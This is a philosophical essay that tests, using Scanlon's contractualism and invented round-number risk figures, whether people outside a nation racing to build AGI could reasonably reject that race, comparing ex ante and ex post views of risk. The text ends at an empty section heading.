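# Could a foreigner reasonably reject a national AI race? Contractualism and small risks to billions of people

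## The foreigner's objection and the theory that tests it

A state that races to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before its rivals may slightly raise the chance that AI kills everyone on Earth. Nearly all the people who would bear that risk live in other countries and have no vote in the racing state. The added danger to each of them is too small to notice over a lifetime. The main benefit goes to the state's own citizens, who become less likely to end up under a rival's power. Whether a foreigner has a good moral objection to the race depends on how to weigh small risks to very many people, which moral philosophers disagree about. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, suits the question because it makes the rightness of an action depend on whether we can justify it to each person it affects.

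A national AI race is a contest between states to get very powerful AI first. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing when its decisions about frontier AI are motivated mainly by the wish to get AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The Trump administration stated this aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the paper quotes: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

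Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reconstruct the argument for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain an advantage large enough to dominate the world; a nation's security depends on who controls it first; and somebody else is already racing or soon will be. But they warn that a rival may overtake the racer, that the race may set off a war, and that people may lose control of the AI. Of these dangers, only loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races, and it could kill people in countries that took no part. Rendall and his colleagues also doubt that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, so the contest may be less advanced than American rhetoric suggests.

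A state can choose *racing*, which means speeding up its AI development to get ahead of rivals, or *restraint*, which means accepting a slower and safer pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the state that wins. If they are right, the foreigner hardly needs a moral theory to object, since nobody has much reason to want the race. Her objection is interesting only if racing protects the state's citizens, so we can assume that it does and consider whether that justifies racing.

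### How Scanlon's test works

In Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the test is what people could reasonably reject, not what they actually reject. A foreigner who has never heard of AI may therefore have a decisive objection to it, while protesting against AI doesn't guarantee that someone has one.

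The test applies to acts only through principles. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) uses "principle" to mean a claim that certain considerations give anyone sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain conditions. For the race, the principle would be roughly that a state may add slightly to everyone's risk of death when doing so makes its own citizens safer from domination. Scanlon looks at principles because people have reason to care about more than the effects of one act. Small effects can accumulate for a single person. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, each of many polluting acts shortens people's lives by less than a minute. Contractualism allows these losses to be added together within each person's life. People also have reason to want what John Stuart Mill called security, a justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways.

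The foreigner can use both points. If one state may race on these terms, then so may others, and the same state may race again. A single race is therefore the easiest case for the state to defend.

Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Even if a principle burdens her heavily, she has no ground for rejecting it if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Scanlon uses "reasonable" to mean what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. The word is not meant as a moral verdict, since someone who ignores plain evidence is unreasonable in this sense without being wicked. The foreigner therefore has to base her objection on what the race does to her. She cannot reject it on the ground that it is wrong or violates her rights, because the theory is meant to explain wrongness and rights. Her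 *complaint* against an option is her objection to it, and its strength depends on how much worse off the option leaves her than the alternative would.

Philosophers dispute how much belongs in the comparison. Parfit read Scanlon as weighing only the gains and losses in the case at hand. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Parfit concluded that, on this reading, Grey must give up the organ, though most people do not believe he must. Scanlon replies that the comparison has to include what it is like to live under the principle. If organs went to whoever would gain most from them, nobody, including White, could count on keeping their own.

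The reply helps the foreigner somewhat. She can say that the race harms her beyond the added risk, because she also loses the assurance that other governments will not risk her life for their own ends. Citizens can answer that they also want assurance that their own government will protect them. Both assurances are hard to quantify, and Scanlon concedes that such considerations make his theory's conclusions less clear than if it compared only years of life or pain. The figures below leave both assurances out.

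The test also does not depend on individual tastes. Scanlon works with *generic reasons*, the reasons that anyone would have in a given position. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, suggests that generic reasons serve two purposes. They spare the theorist from finding out what every affected individual would actually prefer, and they screen out idiosyncratic or objectionable preferences. "The foreigner" is the position of anyone who lives outside the racing state, shares the added danger and gets none of the protection. The objection is equally strong whether a particular foreigner is unusually anxious or wants the world to end.

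Her reasons must also be personal. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a "personal-reasons restriction", under which individuals can reject a principle only for its impact on themselves, and not for impersonal reasons such as the sum of well-being in the world. This restriction matters a great deal when the danger is extinction, because many people would say that the worst thing about human extinction is that humanity ends and no later generation ever lives. The foreigner may not reject a principle on that ground, but she can object that she herself might die early.

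Personal reasons can concern more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that allots burdens by race. The people it burdens can reject it as disrespectful, even though a random rule would burden someone just as heavily. A foreigner might similarly complain that the state treats her nationality as a reason to gamble with her life. But her complaint is weakened by the fact that a race that risks killing everyone exposes the state's own citizens to the same danger.

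### Why Scanlon refused to add complaints

The remaining restriction gives the foreigner the most trouble. Scanlon's 1998 theory allows only *pairwise comparison*, which sets one person's complaint against one other person's, regardless of how many people share each. This rules out *aggregation*, which adds up different people's complaints so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Curran illustrates the restriction with a choice between saving a hundred people from a headache and saving one person from death. Each headache must be compared with the death separately, and the death outweighs it every time.

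Scanlon's best-known argument for the restriction is a case called Transmitter Room. Jones, a technician, has had an accident at a television station that is broadcasting a World Cup match to millions of people. Equipment has fallen on him and is giving him very painful electric shocks. The station can either interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes to free him now or leave him in pain until the match ends.

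If we add complaints together, the small losses of viewers who each miss fifteen minutes of football should eventually outweigh Jones's pain, given enough viewers, and the station should leave him where he is. Scanlon thought this plainly mistaken. The pairwise method compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and his is always stronger, so the size of the audience doesn't matter. The method rests on the idea that each person has one life to live and no one lives through the combined losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to John Rawls, who called it the separateness of persons.

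The restriction also has drawbacks. Parfit imagined that Blue and a great many other people each face 100 days of pain. One treatment would spare Blue all 100 days, and another would spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Blue would lose 90 days of relief under the second treatment, while each other person would lose only 10 under the first, so the pairwise method favours Blue even against a million others. Parfit found this clearly false, though a contractualist can accept it with some discomfort.

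Rescue cases are even harder for the theory. Suppose one swimmer is stuck on a rock as the tide rises, five are stuck on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint against drowning, so comparing them in pairs produces a tie, and no single person's complaint includes the fact that there are five on one side. In 1998 Scanlon tried to justify saving the five by treating the extra swimmers as tie-breakers. If the lifeguard ignores the numbers, he argued, one of the five can object that her presence makes no difference. Michael Otsuka answered that this objection doesn't give any swimmer a sufficient personal reason to reject anything, and Scanlon now agrees with him.

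He has gone further, and now calls it a mistake to have barred aggregation altogether. His new argument starts from the lone swimmer, who must judge whether she can reasonably reject a principle that saves the five. Under contractualism she must take account of everyone's reasons, including those of all five. Their reasons thus become considerations for her, and one person's considerations add up in the ordinary way, as when a father has two reasons to go home early because his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. One of the five claims balances the lone swimmer's own, but nothing balances the other four, so she cannot reasonably reject the principle.

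As Scanlon points out, this leaves the theory lopsided. Reasons *against* rejecting a principle add up, but reasons *for* rejecting it do not, since a ground for rejection still has to belong to a single person. Others on her side can help her only indirectly, by offsetting some of the claims against her. The argument also works only where the stakes are equal, as when every swimmer would drown. To weigh many small harms against a few large ones, Scanlon would need to establish how many small harms equal a large one, and he says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

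He has also changed his mind about why Jones wins. On the 2025 account, a reason can be added to others only if it is relevant to the decision, and relevance depends on the parties' relationship as well as the size of the harm. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may even have sold them one. But that expectation lapses when a man is in agony, much as a promise can lapse when keeping it would leave a third person in serious need. The viewers then have no relevant reasons to add up. It is much less obvious that a very small chance of death would become irrelevant in the same way.

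### What a state owes to people who are not its citizens

Scanlon's test has no citizenship requirement. A person has standing to reject a principle because she can assess reasons and act on them, and people in every country can do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats contractualist principles as global in scope. Scanlon holds that even strangers stand in a moral relationship, which is why someone can blame a thief she has never met.

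Other social contract theories would treat the foreigner less well. In the tradition that runs from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, morality consists of cooperation that benefits everyone who takes part, so a poor country with little to offer or threaten might get very little from it. Gerald Gaus requires that each person have sufficient reason, by his or her own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule at all. Scanlon objects that this lets one person who cares nothing for certain others block any duty to help them. If he is right, citizens could escape duties to foreigners by not caring about them. Scanlon's own theory gives citizens no such veto, because they must weigh a foreigner's reasons whether or not they care about her.

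A government may still give its own citizens priority, provided that foreigners could not reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Scanlon's treatment of promises suggests how such priority might work. A promise gives its recipient a special claim, which in many cases holds even when breaking the promise would do someone else slightly more good. The claim can fail when keeping the promise would impose a grave enough burden on a third party. A government that has undertaken to defend its people is in a similar position, and the foreigner is the third party.

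The foreigners considered here are all alive now, so their complaints don't depend on resolving two problems about future people. Extinction would prevent later generations from existing, but whether someone who never exists can have a complaint is a hard question. Even if later people do exist, today's choices affect which individuals they will be, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

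### The running case

The following case is invented. Its round numbers make the moral theories easy to compare and are not estimates of real AI risk, on which informed people differ widely.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Citizens of the racing state | 340 million |
| Foreigners | 7.9 billion |
| Added risk of death from racing, for every person (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fall in each citizen's chance of domination by a rival power (*q*) | 1 in 100 |
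| Badness of domination, counting death as 1 (*h*) | 1/5 |
| Gain to foreigners from racing | none, to begin with |

The *added risk* is how much higher each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is under racing than under restraint. Restraint may carry risk too. If the chance were 300 in 10,000 under restraint, it would be 301 in 10,000 under racing. Citizens face the increase along with everyone else. The value of *h* means that certain domination would be as bad for a person as a one-in-five chance of death. Some people, especially those who have lived under an occupying power, would set *h* much higher, which would help the state's case.

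The assumption that foreigners gain nothing is a deliberate simplification, made to keep the foreigner's objection as clear as possible. In reality, citizens of an allied country might well prefer that the racing state win, and people elsewhere might benefit from the technology or suffer under the winner.

With *q* and *h* fixed, the *break-even risk* for a moral view is the value of *r* above which the race is wrong on that view. This is more useful than a yes or no, because almost any view implies that a race is wrong if it is likely enough to kill everyone, but views differ on how small the risk must be before the state may go ahead.

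Across 7.9 billion foreigners, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to 790,000 expected deaths, plus another 34,000 among the state's own citizens. These are averages, since the catastrophe would either kill everyone or not happen. Still, if a government proposed a policy with an expected toll of 790,000 foreign lives, most people would think it owed other countries an extraordinarily good explanation.

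It is less clear whom the explanation would be for. Fried complains that contractualists have tested their principles on a handful of odd cases, and that the principles fail for ordinary, useful activities that carry some risk to others. In Transmitter Room everybody knows that Jones is the one in pain, but nobody can say whom the race would harm. Like Jones, the foreigner could be badly harmed, but like a television viewer, she can expect to suffer little. Which comparison matters depends on whether one judges the race by people's prospects (*ex ante*) or by how things turn out for them (*ex post*), and contractualists disagree about which to use. On either view, she cannot claim the 790,000 deaths as her own complaint. Each of the 7.9 billion foreigners can object only on behalf of her own life, and racing adds at most 1 in 10,000 to her chance of losing it.

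## Judging the race by each person's prospects

*Ex ante contractualism* judges an option by the prospects it gives each identified person, so a possible harm counts for less when that person is less likely to suffer it. The foreigner's complaint against racing is therefore only one ten-thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. In the general procedure described in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), each person multiplies every burden that a principle might bring her by its likelihood and adds up the results. She can reasonably reject the principle if her total is high and some alternative gives nobody a total as high. This procedure adds up burdens only within one person's life, which contractualism allows.

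*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante view. In 1998, Scanlon judged principles by how people's lives turn out. He later adopted the ex ante view and credited an early version of Frick's paper.

### The vaccine that will fail some children

Frick's main case is called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million children if nobody acts, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will still permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of getting no protection and dying. Its failures are independent, so failing one child makes it no more or less likely to fail another. About a thousand children will probably die, and it is practically certain that at least one will.

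Ex ante contractualists choose Vaccine 2. Before anyone receives it, each child has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and Frick thinks escaping certain paralysis is worth that risk. Suikkanen agrees that this is the intuitive answer. We already immunise children against non-fatal diseases knowing that side effects may kill a few of them. Vaccine 2 is hard to defend if we look only at outcomes, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg.

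Frick's argument begins with a single child. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts figures on it before arguing against it. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and score full health at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2. The other 999,999 children face the same odds and have the same interests. If the gamble is right for each child alone, it is hard to say whom we wrong by offering it to all of them.

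Frick tests whether we can justify a social risk to everyone by breaking it into one gamble per person. When a policy passes this test, officials can tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they did what was best for that child given the information they had. They could not say this about Vaccine 1. Rüger calls the underlying rule the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any other option does. He admits he finds the argument "very seductive".

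Judging policies by each person's prospects can rule out one policy and allow another with the same death toll. Vaccine 3 would fully protect 999,000 children but would not work for 1,000 others because of their genes, and the doctors know who those children are. Each of the 1,000 would face certain death, so the policy is not a good gamble for them. Ex ante contractualists therefore rank Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3. Frick thinks knowing that someone will die is morally different from knowing who will die, and he objects that judging policies by their outcomes obscures this difference.

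In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) reaches the ex ante view by considering public policy. Almost any large public programme eventually kills somebody, so James argues that most policy would be very hard to justify if people could object on the basis of actual outcomes. But if they can object only to their prospects, contractualism risks becoming ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James therefore lets officials use cost-benefit reasoning only where people generally stand to benefit and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks they have to run.

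### When one group gains and the other only bears the risk

The race fails that condition, at least on the figures assumed here. A guardian who cared only about the foreigner would refuse the gamble, since it gives her a small extra chance of death and no benefit. The state could not truthfully tell her that it had acted in her interest. So the argument for Vaccine 2 does not support racing.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) uses Frick's phrase "competitive at the ex ante stage" for such cases and notes that we cannot break them up into a set of identical gambles. Someone has to lose, so we have to compare the losers' prospects with those of the people who would lose under the alternative.

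Frick makes this comparison in his Miners case. Jones is stuck in a mineshaft and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average, the safety work would save two lives, while the rescue would save one. Frick would still rescue Jones. Almost everyone would save Jones if the alternative were cutting the risk for just one worker, Bob. Each of the hundred workers has the same complaint as Bob, and contractualism doesn't let them pool their complaints.

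Endörfer applies the same reasoning to air travel. He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one in a million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will probably get hurt. But the ex ante view permits the flights, because they make each person's prospects only slightly worse, while a ban would certainly deprive would-be passengers of the benefits of flying. Endörfer thinks this reveals a weakness in the view, but he doesn't dispute that the result follows from it.

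Like the people under the flight paths, foreigners bear the danger without getting the benefit. But the racing state's citizens are also in danger, and that changes the calculation.

### The verdict on the race

Start with what a citizen would lose under restraint. The protection that racing gives her is worth *qh*, the fall in her chance of domination times the badness of domination. That comes to 1 in 500, the same as avoiding a 20 in 10,000 chance of death. But racing also exposes her to the added risk *r*. Her complaint against restraint is what remains after subtracting it:

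*qh* − *r* = 20 in 10,000 − 1 in 10,000 = 19 in 10,000

The foreigner's complaint against racing is *r*, or 1 in 10,000. The citizen's complaint is nineteen times as strong, so the foreigner cannot reasonably reject the race.

The foreigner can reject the race once her complaint is the stronger one. This happens when *r* > *qh* − *r*, or 2*r* > *qh*, which with these figures means an added risk above 1 in 1,000. Racing makes the nation's own citizens worse off overall only when *r* > *qh*, which means an added risk above 1 in 500.

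The table gives the complaints at several levels of risk, in ten-thousandths of a certain death.

| Added risk (*r*) | Foreigner's complaint against racing | Citizen's complaint against restraint | Is racing good for citizens? | Is racing permissible ex ante? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 19 | yes | yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 15 | yes | yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | yes | tie |
| 15 in 10,000 | 15 | 5 | yes | no |
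| 1 in 500 | 20 | 0 | neutral | no |
| 25 in 10,000 | 25 | none | no | no |

The foreigner's case is stronger because the citizens share her danger. Every increase in *r* strengthens her complaint and weakens theirs by the same amount. If the citizens could survive the catastrophe in bunkers, their complaint against restraint would stay at 20 in 10,000, and she couldn't reject the race until the added risk passed 1 in 500. Because they can't, the break-even risk is half that, or 1 in 1,000.

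Even so, her objection restrains a self-interested nation only when the added risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Below that range, her complaint isn't strong enough. Above it, a government that cared only about its own citizens and had the right figures would stop anyway. Changing *q* or *h* moves both thresholds, but the upper one is always twice the lower. If domination were as bad as death, they would be 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. Real governments may race even when it is bad for their own people, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they would be doing. In that case, both the foreigner and the citizens are right to object.

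The formula includes neither the number of foreigners nor the number of citizens. Its verdict is the same whether 7.9 billion people live outside the racing state or only one does, so the 790,000 expected foreign deaths don't affect it. A microstate with forty thousand inhabitants could also impose the same risk on the rest of the world for the same gain to each of its citizens. Most people would find this harder to accept than a choice in favour of Jones, who is certain to die without help.

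The state also can't defend the race by saying that the foreigner might have been born a citizen. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, points out that Frick's test depends on how risk is distributed among people at the moment of choice, regardless of the chances they had earlier. When the state decides whether to race, the foreigner already knows that she lives elsewhere.

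### Could the foreigner veto any uncompensated risk?

The 1 in 1,000 threshold depends on weighing the foreigner's loss against the citizen's. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) defends a stricter rule, under which governments should allow a risky activity only if its expected value is not negative for anyone. Morgan-Knapp's example is hydraulic fracturing near his home, which he expects would expose him to pollution and pay him nothing. He thinks he could reasonably reject it even if others gained much more than he lost. Under this rule, the foreigner could reject a race that added any risk to her, unless the state gave her a benefit that made up for it.

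This is hard to reconcile with Scanlon's comparison of burdens, because restraint also burdens the citizen who becomes more exposed to domination. Morgan-Knapp sees that a simple veto would forbid far too much, since the Amish, who gain nothing from passenger flights, could ground every airliner. He would therefore require the people who profit from a risk to share their gains with those who would otherwise lose. When sharing is easy, his rule fits Scanlon's theory well, because there is then an alternative that burdens nobody very much. But when sharing is impossible, the rule protects the foreigner by giving no weight to the citizen's complaint, and the comparison behind the 1 in 1,000 threshold seems fairer to both.

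Rahul Kumar, who defended ex ante contractualism in *Risking and Wronging* (2015), proposes a milder restriction. In a passage that Endörfer quotes, Kumar says that a principle permitting commercial aviation should require airlines to take due care and entitle anyone they injure to compensation. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. As Endörfer remarks, the ex ante arithmetic would permit flying even without compensation, so the lack of compensation doesn't make the race wrong. But an ex ante contractualist who was reassured about aviation because victims would be compensated should be less comfortable about the race.

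The requirement of due care applies to the race. Endörfer traces it to Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. A race with a risk of 1 in 10,000 is therefore impermissible if the state could have raced more safely with little sacrifice.

Suppose that more safety testing would halve the added risk, to 1 in 20,000, but slow the state down and so reduce its citizens' protection. The foreigner can insist on the testing as long as citizens lose less than a twentieth of that protection. A twentieth is worth as much to a citizen as avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. She gets half of that back because the testing makes her safer too, so her net loss equals the foreigner's gain of 1 in 20,000. Citizens who considered only themselves would give up at most a fortieth of their protection. So the foreigner can sometimes reject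 racing without the extra testing, even when the risk is too low for her to reject racing altogether.

### Policies that are certain to kill someone

Scanlon's original worry about the ex ante view was that it would allow terrible rules as long as everyone had good odds. For example, a government could pick a tiny minority at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the discoveries improved everyone's prospects, including those of the people later chosen, nobody could object in advance. Suikkanen lists this among the main reasons for rejecting the view.

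James replies that the problem with the experiments lies in people's interest in deciding what happens to their own bodies, not in the odds, and suggests that this interest may be weighty enough that medical benefits don't count against it. The reply is plausible, but it does little for the foreigner. Forced experiments can't be done without their victims, whereas the racing state gains nothing from her death and would much prefer that she lived. She does have one grievance that the people in the experiment lottery lack, because they could at least look forward to better medicine and she has no comparable benefit to expect.

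Suikkanen retells a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which nobody is used. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You are the only person who can operate the mine detector, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The mine will harm its victim ten times as much as pneumonia will harm you. Each labourer has a 1 in 100 chance of being the victim, so each one's discounted complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, and on the ex ante view you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake, because we know that someone will suffer the full injury, and not knowing who gives us no reason to discount that person's complaint.

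James would treat the case as an easy rescue, in which a substantial chance of death for each labourer defeats your appeal to a mild illness. This may not be consistent with discounting harms by their probability, since a 1 in 100 chance of a harm ten times as great as yours would still count for less than yours. Even if it is consistent, it works only where each person's risk is substantial, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 probably is not.

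The race has little in common with the experiments or the mine, though, because racing is not certain to kill anyone. There is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it makes no difference to who lives. Reibetanz Moreau's argument starts from an unlucky person who definitely exists but whose name we don't know. A government that races under the assumed figures has no reason to believe there will be such a person. It would have good reason if the same risk struck people independently, because hundreds of thousands of foreigners would then almost certainly die.

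Endörfer's own objection is about how we treat victims after they are hurt. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for an injury from falling debris, and that the risk of injury is one in a million. Paying 50 cents to everyone under the flight path then has the same expected value for each of them as paying $500,000 to each person who gets hurt. An ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer compensating the injured, and if the payment to everyone rose to a dollar, she would have to prefer that instead. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that he has already had his 50 cents. He is surely right, but his objection doesn't apply to extinction, because it depends on there being a survivor whom we could help and don't.

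James says that ex ante contractualists must firmly deny moral luck, the idea that how an act turns out can change whether it was right. They must therefore accept the uncomfortable conclusion that a state that raced at a 1 in 10,000 risk, took due care and destroyed humanity would have done nothing wrong. On the same view, a state that raced at a 1 in 600 risk would have wronged every foreigner even if no disaster followed.

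### Does it matter who knows what?

Rüger argues that the ex ante view lets trivial facts about what people know decide who lives. He changes Vaccine 3 so that doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom it cannot help, but a computer failure has wiped out the names. Each child then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them. Under the ex ante view, the doctors may give the vaccine only if the names are lost, even though the vaccine and the children are the same either way.

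Rüger presses the point with a case called Glass Box Villain. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, cracking the glass and permanently disfiguring the people inside. If you refuse to choose, he will kill all 26. Rüger scores full health at 10, disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0.

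If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, because no one else has nearly as much to lose. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. A shot at that box leaves each of them with an expected score of 9.62, against 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so every hostage should want him to shoot at the ordinary box. Rüger finds it incredible that opaque glass could make it right to let someone die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury, which he says is just the sort of trade contractualists set out to rule out.

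The number of boxes also matters. On Rüger's scores, the same calculation would favour saving the person in the ordinary box if there were fewer than 20 hostages behind heavy glass. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, and he has a point, since nobody adds one hostage's complaint to another's. Extra hostages change the answer by making each person less likely to be the one who dies. But when everyone has the same prospects, each person's expected score is the total divided by the number of people. The ex ante view and a plain sum therefore always agree in such cases, which explains why Rüger suspects that the ex ante view brings in the sum indirectly.

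Neither of Rüger's charges applies to the added risk from racing. Adding another billion foreigners wouldn't change the risk to the existing ones, so the numbers can't affect the verdict through each person's odds, as they do with the boxes. The race also has no victims whose identities are hidden. You already know that a shot at the ordinary box would kill someone, and opening the boxes reveals who. Everyone knows who would die from the race, but not whether it will happen. New evidence could still change *r*, and Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk as we see it. But no discovery could single out one foreigner as the race's victim.

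A larger version of Miners poses a more damaging problem for the ex ante view. With 1,000 future workers instead of 100, rescuing Jones means accepting about twenty expected deaths. Each worker's complaint is as weak as before, so on this view we should still rescue Jones. Frick concedes that here the view "goes too far". He thinks that at some number of expected deaths we ought to let Jones die, and that contractualists need another principle, about people's well-being in general, to explain why. John (2014), an earlier defender of the view, also warned in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that it might be impossible to reconcile with all our moral intuitions and might supply only part of an ethics of risk.

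Rüger considers this rescue ad hoc. If Frick may appeal to general well-being whenever his theory has an unwelcome implication, people who judge by outcomes may do the same, and contractualism explains only the cases that never posed a problem for it.

Rüger thinks numbers can matter in Miners for a reason that contractualists could accept. The more people work in the unsafe mine, the more likely it is that at least one of them will die there, and that person will suffer the whole loss. Foreigners can't use this argument, because having more of them doesn't make the race more likely to kill someone. It only raises the number who would die if it did. They need something like the principle that Frick adds from outside the theory to make their numbers count. If twenty expected deaths may be enough to outweigh the certain death of one trapped miner, an ex ante contractualist can't dismiss 790,000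 expected deaths merely because each foreigner's risk is small.

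## Judging the race by its outcomes, when everyone dies or no one does

*Ex post contractualism* judges an option by the outcomes people end up with, whoever those people turn out to be. If a policy kills someone, she has a complaint about her death, however small her risk was beforehand. Although this seems to give the foreigner a far stronger objection than she has when only her prospects count, the most plausible version of the view weakens that objection a great deal, because the race would kill either everyone or no one.

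Suikkanen explains that to apply contractualism as Scanlon did in 1998, we imagine worlds that differ only in the principle people follow, and see how everyone's life goes in each. People then object to the burdens their world's principle has caused them. A government deciding today can't see how things will turn out, so it has to rely on the pattern of outcomes it can foresee. For example, it may know that a policy will kill one person but not know which one.

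### A death that is certain to fall on someone

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka defends a view of this kind. Steuwer retells Otsuka's best-known case, Dust, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, and the government can contain it in two ways. The first releases a hazard over Florida that will cause Bob Johnson of Boca Raton to lose a leg. The second releases dust over California that will kill exactly one of forty million inhabitants. The victim will be someone with a particular genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who has it.

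If we look at the prospects of each named Californian, the risk is one in forty million, about as trivial as the risk of cooking with gas. On this view, Bob's complaint is much stronger, so the government should release the dust. Most people would instead say that Bob should lose his leg so that nobody dies. Otsuka explains this by saying that the small risks in Dust add up to a death that one real person will suffer, whereas nobody in Transmitter Room experiences the combined disappointment of millions of football fans. Otsuka would therefore discount a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by the chance that a particular person will. In Dust someone is certain to die, so the complaint would not be discounted at all.

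In a variant called Wheel, nobody has the predisposition. A giant roulette wheel in the sky picks a Californian at random and drops a ball on her. Otsuka thinks Bob should still lose his leg. Steuwer disagrees, because when the government makes its choice, no particular Californian is certain to die. He imagines the president apologising to "the Californian who is going to die". In Dust those words would refer to one particular person, even if nobody could name her, but in Wheel they would address a mixture of the people who die in different possible futures. Steuwer doubts that this counts as justifying a policy to each person.

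Scanlon's later turn towards the ex ante view was more limited than Suikkanen suggests. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that we should *sometimes* take the risk of harm into account ex ante. He was answering an example of Alex Voorhoeve's that seemed to be a problem for his account of responsibility, and he traced the problem to the way contractualism handles risk. That leaves open which perspective suits a danger to all of humanity, so neither side can cite him in support of its view of the race.

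### Would the view ground every aeroplane?

As James pointed out, almost any large public programme eventually kills somebody, so ex post contractualists seem committed to banning much of ordinary life. Scanlon's 1998 answer to this problem was that people may continue risky activities if they take reasonable precautions. But precautions seldom prevent every death, and a single death produces a stronger complaint than any airline passenger would have against a ban on flying.

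Sune Holm, whose reply Suikkanen adopts, points out that many of these activities also save lives. If we banned aviation, some patients would die because a doctor or a donated organ arrived too late, and their complaints would be as strong as those of people hit by falling debris. This reply works for aviation but not for activities that kill a few people and only entertain the rest. The racing state can use it too if conquest by a rival would kill some of its citizens.

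Suikkanen's own solution combines the two perspectives. He judges principles by how things turn out, but lets people object to having lived under a risk as well as to what happened to them. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in serious danger. If it fires, Smith has two complaints, that he was killed and that he was put in danger, and under contractualism one person's complaints can be added together.

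In Mass Vaccination, this favours the vaccine that fails one child in a thousand. A child who gets the safe vaccine can complain about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies because the riskier one fails can complain about death and about having faced a very small risk of it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the paralysed child has the stronger case overall.

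Suppose that a complaint about a risk is proportional to the expected harm, and that losing the use of a leg is a fifth as bad as death, as on Rüger's scores. Living under a risk must then count for about four times its expected harm to justify the riskier vaccine. In the race, a citizen who ends up under a rival's rule can complain about domination, which is also a fifth as bad as death, and about an added risk of domination with an expected harm of 1/500 of a death. A foreigner whom the race kills can complain about death and about an added 1 in 10,000 risk of it. For the citizen's total complaint to be greater, living under a risk would have to count for about 420 times its expected harm, so the weight that justifies the riskier vaccine is far too small to justify the race.

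This helps the foreigner less than it seems to. Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts we find plausible, because we can choose how much weight to give risks. So his view can accommodate a verdict on the race, but it can't independently support one. The verdict also depends on which outcome we examine, and the race will probably turn out like the game in which Smith survives. If nobody dies and no rival takes over, the foreigner and the citizen can complain only about the risks they ran, and the citizen ran the worse risk.

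### When the death may never happen

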